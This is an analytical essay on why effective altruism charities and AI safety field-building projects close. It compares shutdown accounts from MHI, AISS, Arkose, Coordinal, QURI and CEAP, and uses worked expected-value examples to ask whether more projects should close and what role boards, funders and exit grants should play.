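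QURI, which makes free software for estimates and forecasts, was closing because its founder was leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, which seemed to have higher expected value than continuing. It had enough money to maintain its main tools for at least four years, although the founder did feel short of computing power. Of the organizations in or near AI safety described here, QURI's reasoning is the closest to MHI's about how else resources could be used, though QURI's main resource was one person's time. When a reader offered to take QURI over, the founder doubted there was much to take over, because it had no full-time staff and little intellectual property.

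### How the accounts compare

| | MHI | AISS | Arkose | Coordinal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Better uses for the money | Money and burnout | Money | Burnout, money and doubts about the idea |
| Evidence on results | Pilot data and a review of studies | None | Survey percentages | Benchmark scores and a failed demonstration |
| Alternatives considered | Other work in Ghana, other family planning | Reopening later, perhaps under someone else | Changing the programme to suit funders | Joining another organization |
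| What happened to money and services | Money went to other organizations | Charity and fiscal sponsorship continued | Website stayed up | Company dormant, software kept |
| Main lessons | Do fewer things, spend more on monitoring | Funders should tell applicants where they stand | Others should try, but carefully | Get proper funding, show work early |

Only MHI published enough for a reader to check the decision and disagree with it. Arkose published enough figures to correct the headline percentage, but not enough to judge the programme. Hepburn disclosed nothing about whether AISS's services worked, but the comments explain unusually clearly how a funder's silence can hurt an applicant.

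MHI's founders also had an advantage in writing because they decided to close while they still had money. They then spent two or three months winding it up and preparing their results for publication. A founder whose money has run out has to do that work unpaid, probably while looking for a job. The fullest accounts will therefore tend to come from projects that chose to close, and anyone who learns about closures from shutdown writeups will overestimate how often projects close because of evidence. Coordinal's founder is an exception, and wrote thousands of words after the project failed to get funding.

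### What publication did for MHI

Eustis-Guthrie didn't expect many people to read MHI's shutdown writeup. She told Rodriguez that while Williamson was writing it, part of her wanted to suggest he do something more useful. She thought the closure would disappoint people and hurt her career somewhat.

The post received 393 karma, the EA Forum's vote score. Commenters praised the founders' integrity, and one of them disclosed being their friend from the same AIM programme. Eustis-Guthrie was surprised, and said she probably wouldn't have been invited for an interview if MHI had succeeded. Founders can't count on this reception, since the AISS announcement has 117 karma and Coordinal's has 19 and no comments.

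One reader of the post asked for the data and code, and objected that MHI often reported "no significant difference" when its samples were too small to rule one out. The reader wanted confidence intervals, or an analysis of how the results should affect a decision. MHI replied that a forthcoming journal article would include all the data and more advanced statistics. Another reader asked how a programme could raise contraceptive use without preventing pregnancies. The reply gave two explanations that were not in the post: some programmes only get women to start contraception sooner, and the women who respond may already be more careful and so at lower risk.

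The founders also wanted to change what other people funded. In April 2024, Eustis-Guthrie published *The case against funding postpartum family planning* on Devex, an international development news site. She wrote that MHI was closing "not because we lack funding" but because the work wasn't worth donors' limited money and health workers' time.

Major funders of family planning were harder to persuade than the forum's readers. Someone who worked at one of them, and was committed to evidence, warned Eustis-Guthrie that she couldn't tell funders the intervention didn't work very well, and said they would never spend less on it and move the money elsewhere. Eustis-Guthrie wasn't convinced, but she now talks more about what women told MHI they wanted, and about other kinds of family planning that funders could support. She expects some changes, but not radical ones.

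### What founders leave out

People who may apply to the same funders again have little reason to criticize them. In the comments on AI safety funding, Hepburn wrote that applicants discuss bad experiences privately but don't post about them, and that nobody has the job of collecting their stories. Eustis-Guthrie wrote that global health charities likewise hesitate to complain about burdensome reporting for fear that the donor will withdraw funding. Hepburn may have found it easier to be frank because AISS had already closed, although Ashgro's clients still depend on grants.

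This makes it hard to interpret a mild account like Arkose's. Its staff may have had no complaint beyond the lack of feedback, or they may have had other complaints and kept quiet. Founders also have their own reputations to protect, and "we ran out of money" is easier to write than "our programme didn't work". Arkose offered to show potential donors summaries of its best and worst calls, and examples of people who had found a call actively unhelpful, but it didn't publish them.

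Some explanations leave out details to protect other people's privacy. Coordinal's founder showed the post to both former cofounders before publishing it and said little about the disagreements that led them to part, so readers can't tell how much those disagreements contributed to the closure.

Complaints about funders can also give a skewed picture. Hepburn acknowledged that after AISS closed, many more people reported bad experiences with the LTFF. Applicants who were happy with the fund had no particular reason to get in touch.

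## Whether more field-building projects should close

Most of the AI safety closures described so far came when money or energy ran out, so they are weak evidence of whether the right projects closed. In a comment on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, Joey Savoie, who co-founded AIM and was its chief executive at the time, argued that charities should close more often because their resources could do more good elsewhere. Savoie expected that, in an AIM cohort of six charities, closing the bottom two after two years and moving their staff and money to the top two would do far more good. That closure rate, about 33%, was by Savoie's estimate roughly double AIM's own and far above the rate among charities generally.

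*After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (Charity Entrepreneurship, 2023) earlier estimated that one in five of AIM's charities would close, so the gap may be a bit smaller than Savoie suggested. Both figures are rough estimates from people who run the programme.

### What has to move

The argument can hold even if the bottom two charities do some good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six charities have equal budgets and staff and produce 8, 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 units of good each year. Closing the bottom two loses 4 units. If the top two can absorb the money and staff this frees, but get only half as much good from them as from the same amount of their existing resources, they produce 8 more units. For simplicity, assume that half of this increase comes from the money and half from the people.

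| What moves to the top two | Gain | Loss | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money and people | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Money only | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| People only | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The table is too harsh in one respect, because it counts anything that doesn't move as wasted. Savoie guesses that about 75% of founders who close an AIM charity go on to something most people would regard as very high impact, often at another AIM charity or a place like GiveWell. The post's author replied that those jobs attract excellent applicants anyway. If so, a founder who takes one of these jobs adds only as much as they do it better than the person who would otherwise have been hired.

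In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (2025), Savoie said that charities worry far too much about funding and far too little about talent. On that view, people should probably get more than half the credit in the table, and the case for closing depends on whether they move somewhere that needs them.

Closing an organization might not free its funding for others either. Another commenter pointed out that if MHI had won a big grant from a foundation outside effective altruism, closing it wouldn't have released that money to other AIM charities. Savoie agreed, but said that AIM's charities tend to attract outside money when they are doing well early on, so the weakest rarely have any. The commenter had also noted that outside donors often want to see three or four years of work first. If charities were closed after two years, most would not yet have been able to seek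 that money.

Savoie's argument also depends on correctly identifying the bottom two. If one of them would have grown into an 8, closing both eventually loses 10 units a year, and even a complete transfer leaves the cohort 2 units worse off.

### The Center for Effective Aid Policy

The post's author worries about that mistake. A project with a small chance of enormous success will usually look like a failure at first, and if people praise founders for quitting, some of the rare successes may never happen. The author's example is the Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP), another AIM charity, which lobbied governments to spend foreign aid more cost-effectively. It started in October 2022 with $160,000 and closed in May 2024. Its closing post had received 538 karma, more than MHI's. Judging from the outside, the author thought CEAP was building relationships and expertise that take years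 to produce results, and had closed because those results didn't come quickly.

CEAP's closing post supports only part of this. CEAP had some quick results. Its staff presented to the British Treasury, held meetings in three countries' parliaments in a single month, and saw two Dutch parties promise a larger share of aid to the least developed countries. It ran into trouble when it reached senior decision-makers, many of whom doubted that relying on randomized trials would lead to the best outcomes. Others agreed with CEAP but couldn't do much about it, and plans kept lapsing after the first meeting. CEAP also met influential civil servants who already cared about effectiveness and were struggling to change anything from the inside.

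In the comments, CEAP's director, Mathias Bonde, gave an example of good evidence having little effect. USAID had compared one of its programmes with handing out cash. Cash did better on every measure, but USAID renewed the programme shortly afterwards.

All this is evidence about whether the plan could work, and such evidence is a better reason to stop than slow progress. But CEAP's other problems concerned its founders. Neither had worked in development, and Bonde thought their briefings were far from good enough. Bonde's morale fell so low that Bonde left emails to civil servants unwritten. The other founder left after having a child.

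Bonde concedes that CEAP may have closed too quickly and that five to eight years of work might have changed things. Its adviser in the Netherlands believed that more time and better execution could have got cost-effectiveness into the coalition agreement. Bonde also admits that losing conviction doesn't necessarily mean any facts had changed, since the odds had always been poor.

So the author has a point about the idea, which may deserve another try from founders with experience in development and a narrower goal. It's much harder to argue that this team should have carried on, because one founder had left and the other no longer believed in the project.

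### What a poor pilot should change

Some of the disagreement about long shots is about arithmetic. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of a payoff of 10 and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 2. Its founders run a pilot. Pilots go badly half the time for projects that would eventually succeed, and 90% of the time for projects that wouldn't.

Of 100 such projects, 20 would eventually succeed, and 10 of those would have poor pilots. The other 80 would fail, and 72 of those would have poor pilots. So 82 projects would have poor pilots, and 10 of them would eventually succeed. A poor pilot therefore lowers a project's chance of success from 20% to about 12%, and its expected value from 2 to about 1.2.

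The project should stop if its remaining money and people would produce 1.5 elsewhere, but it should keep going, even after a bad pilot, if they would produce only 1.

If the alternative to each project is worth 1.5, stopping all 82 projects gives up 10 successes, worth 100 in total, and gains 123. The best policy here therefore ends half of the projects that would have succeeded. The author is right that a habit of quitting will end some excellent projects, but that alone doesn't show that people quit too easily.

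The objection is stronger when pilots are less informative. If 80% of eventual successes also had poor pilots, a poor pilot would lower the chance of success only to about 18%. The project would still be worth 1.8, so the founders should continue even if the alternative is worth 1.5. Lobbying and field-building are probably closer to this case than most health programmes, because their results take longer to show.

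The 20% estimate also usually comes from the founders. *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, a grantmaker's account, reports that applicants who want to change a national law or millions of minds treat 1% or 10% as a modest estimate of their chances. It suggests the true figure may be closer to 0.1% or 0.01%. If the project above really had a 5% chance, it was worth 0.5 before the pilot and about 0.3 after it, and the founders shouldn't have started.

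Success stories don't help much with these numbers. One commenter on the cancellations post defended persistence by listing companies that nearly failed. Apple was close to bankruptcy in the 1990s, Google's founders tried and failed to sell it for $1 million, and Nvidia laid off half its staff in 1997. The commenter had also heard the stories of about ten founders in effective altruism, around 70% of whom had felt hopeless at least once. The company examples suggest that successes often look bad early on. But to judge what a bad start means, you also need to know how often failures look bad early on, and a list of successful companies leaves out the ones that failed.

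### Founders, boards and funders

One commenter would leave the decision to the people running the project, since they know it best and closing usually goes against their own interest. Another thinks founders are so attached to their ideas that they should lean towards closing early. The post's author worries about nearly the opposite problem, that founders in effective altruism feel pressure to look unbiased and so give in to critics when they should fight for their projects.

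A third commenter compared this with science, where stubborn people make discoveries and their colleagues look for flaws. Perhaps fewer founders should quit voluntarily, and more should quit because of outside scrutiny. That seems better than asking founders to both advocate for their projects and judge them. It would also help with founders who are too ready to stop. MHI's and CEAP's founders were both unhappy running programmes they no longer believed in, and the grantmaker reports that closing an ineffective project almost always improves a leader's reputation among funders.

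The board is the obvious body to provide that scrutiny. The consultant who had advised more than fifty mission-driven teams thinks deciding whether to close is clearly the board's responsibility, and perhaps the basic reason to have a good board. The consultant wants founders to be further removed from this decision, and wants organizations to ask whether someone else could take on the work or fund it. A board made up of the founder's friends won't do any of this.

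Funders see many more projects than any founder or board does. A commenter suggested that they set clear milestones for each grant and track which milestones predict success. If successful lobbying groups had usually met certain milestones by their second year, a funder could tell a slow starter from a project that won't succeed. Tracking many grants is also how anyone would learn the 50% and 90% figures in the calculation above, since a founder can't learn them from one pilot.

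The same commenter doubted that most funders in effective altruism would do it. Organizations like being left alone, and funders avoid embarrassment by not looking closely at what worked. The commenter thought global health had much less of this problem, mainly because funders there rely on GiveWell's assessments. The grantmaker quotes Kevin Starr of the Mulago Foundation, who says that people in his position never lose their jobs for achieving too little. Funders therefore have some of the same weak incentives as the charities they fund.

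A funder and a founder can also disagree without either being wrong, because the funder compares the project with its next-best grant and the founder compares it with their next-best job. If the grant is worth 1.5 and the job is worth 1, the funder should withdraw after the poor pilot, while the founder has reason to look for a donor whose money would otherwise do less. It therefore makes sense for the funder to decide whether to renew and for the board to decide separately whether to close. A funder's refusal also doesn't reliably show that a project should close. AI Safety Camp's organizers once warned supporters in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, but the camp was still running in 2026.

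### Exit grants

A funder that decides to stop supporting an organization can make a final grant that gives it time to find other donors, who may disagree with the decision. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended what it called an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety, which does research, field-building and advocacy, to cover about a year of general operations. Open Philanthropy didn't say in its announcement why it was leaving, so the grant isn't evidence that it thought the center was weak. The center didn't close, and it still runs a course on AI safety.

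A small project would need much less money. At the budget Arkose had proposed, three months would have cost about $50,000. MHI's founders took about three months to wind up and prepare their results. In that time, Arkose's staff could have looked for new jobs while following up with the people they had called. A funder could make publication a condition of the grant, which would produce more accounts from projects that close for lack of money.

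Some British nonprofits have had help like this. Devex's *Is there a good way for an NGO to go out of business?* describes Stewarding Loss, later The Decelerator, which offered nonprofits money and consultants to help them close responsibly. Its founder, Cassie Robinson, told Devex that closing well is harder when a sudden loss of funding forces an organization to shut. AISS and Arkose had to close without such help.

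### Whether this applies to AI safety

Savoie was writing about AIM's charities. Nobody seems to have published the same argument for AI safety field-building, or measured how often field-building projects close. The closest thing to a record is the "graveyard" of discontinued projects in AISafety.com's directory of the field, described in *Map of AI Safety v2*. Calculating a closure rate from it would require each project's start and end dates, and the total number of projects that have ever existed. The 33% figure therefore still comes from charity entrepreneurship, where it was a judgment.

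There is some reason to think that AI safety projects should close more often than charities started by the incubator AIM. Savoie says that about a third of AIM's charities become leaders in their fields, compared with about one in ten charities started elsewhere in the effective altruism movement, though he attributes part of the difference to AIM's reputation with donors. If AI safety projects resemble the second group, a larger share of them are weak and should close.

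Weak field-building projects are hard to identify. AIM's charities start in cohorts with similar seed money, and researchers can compare many of them by cost-effectiveness. But field-building programmes publish almost nothing that would let anyone rank them, so a funder that closed the bottom third would partly be guessing. Mediocre programmes may also be more valuable than they look. Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving funds many field-building programmes, thinks programmes and events can have a sizable impact without being exceptionally good.

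Marius Hobbhahn argued for more organizations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Hobbhahn, who had just started Apollo Research and admitted to being biased, guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. Hobbhahn argued that many of those people would otherwise do no safety work, so the field would lose little even if more than half of the new organizations failed.

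Hobbhahn wanted more new organizations, which is compatible with more closures. He suggested that two to five people try working together for half a year and disband if it doesn't go well. But his estimate weakens Savoie's argument. If good organizations are turning away plenty of capable people, someone who leaves a closed project for one of them mostly takes a place that another good applicant would have filled. Nearly all the gain from closing then has to come from the money it frees.

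By 2026, people who could found or run an organization seemed scarcer than money, at least for projects that the largest funders liked. Bergal thinks Coefficient's field-building team is more excited about this work than potential founders and staff are. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, was looking for a chief executive, and Kairos, which supports university groups, was about to hire. Someone who endorsed Bergal's article wrote that the field is full of projects that need a founder or a couple of great hires. Bergal was partly recruiting for these organizations, so may have exaggerated. Money was still scarce for projects below the funding bar, as Arkose and Coordinal found.

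If this is right, closing a mediocre project does the most good when it frees an able leader, and may do almost none when a junior team runs the project with an outside donor's money.

An able leader could leave field-building for policy advocacy. Michael Dickens argues in a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities that the AI safety field neglects advocacy. By his quick estimate, work to get safety proposals adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research. He also cites another estimate that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. A field-builder could contribute more in advocacy than in another training programme, but one without policy experience might run into the same trouble as CEAP's founders.
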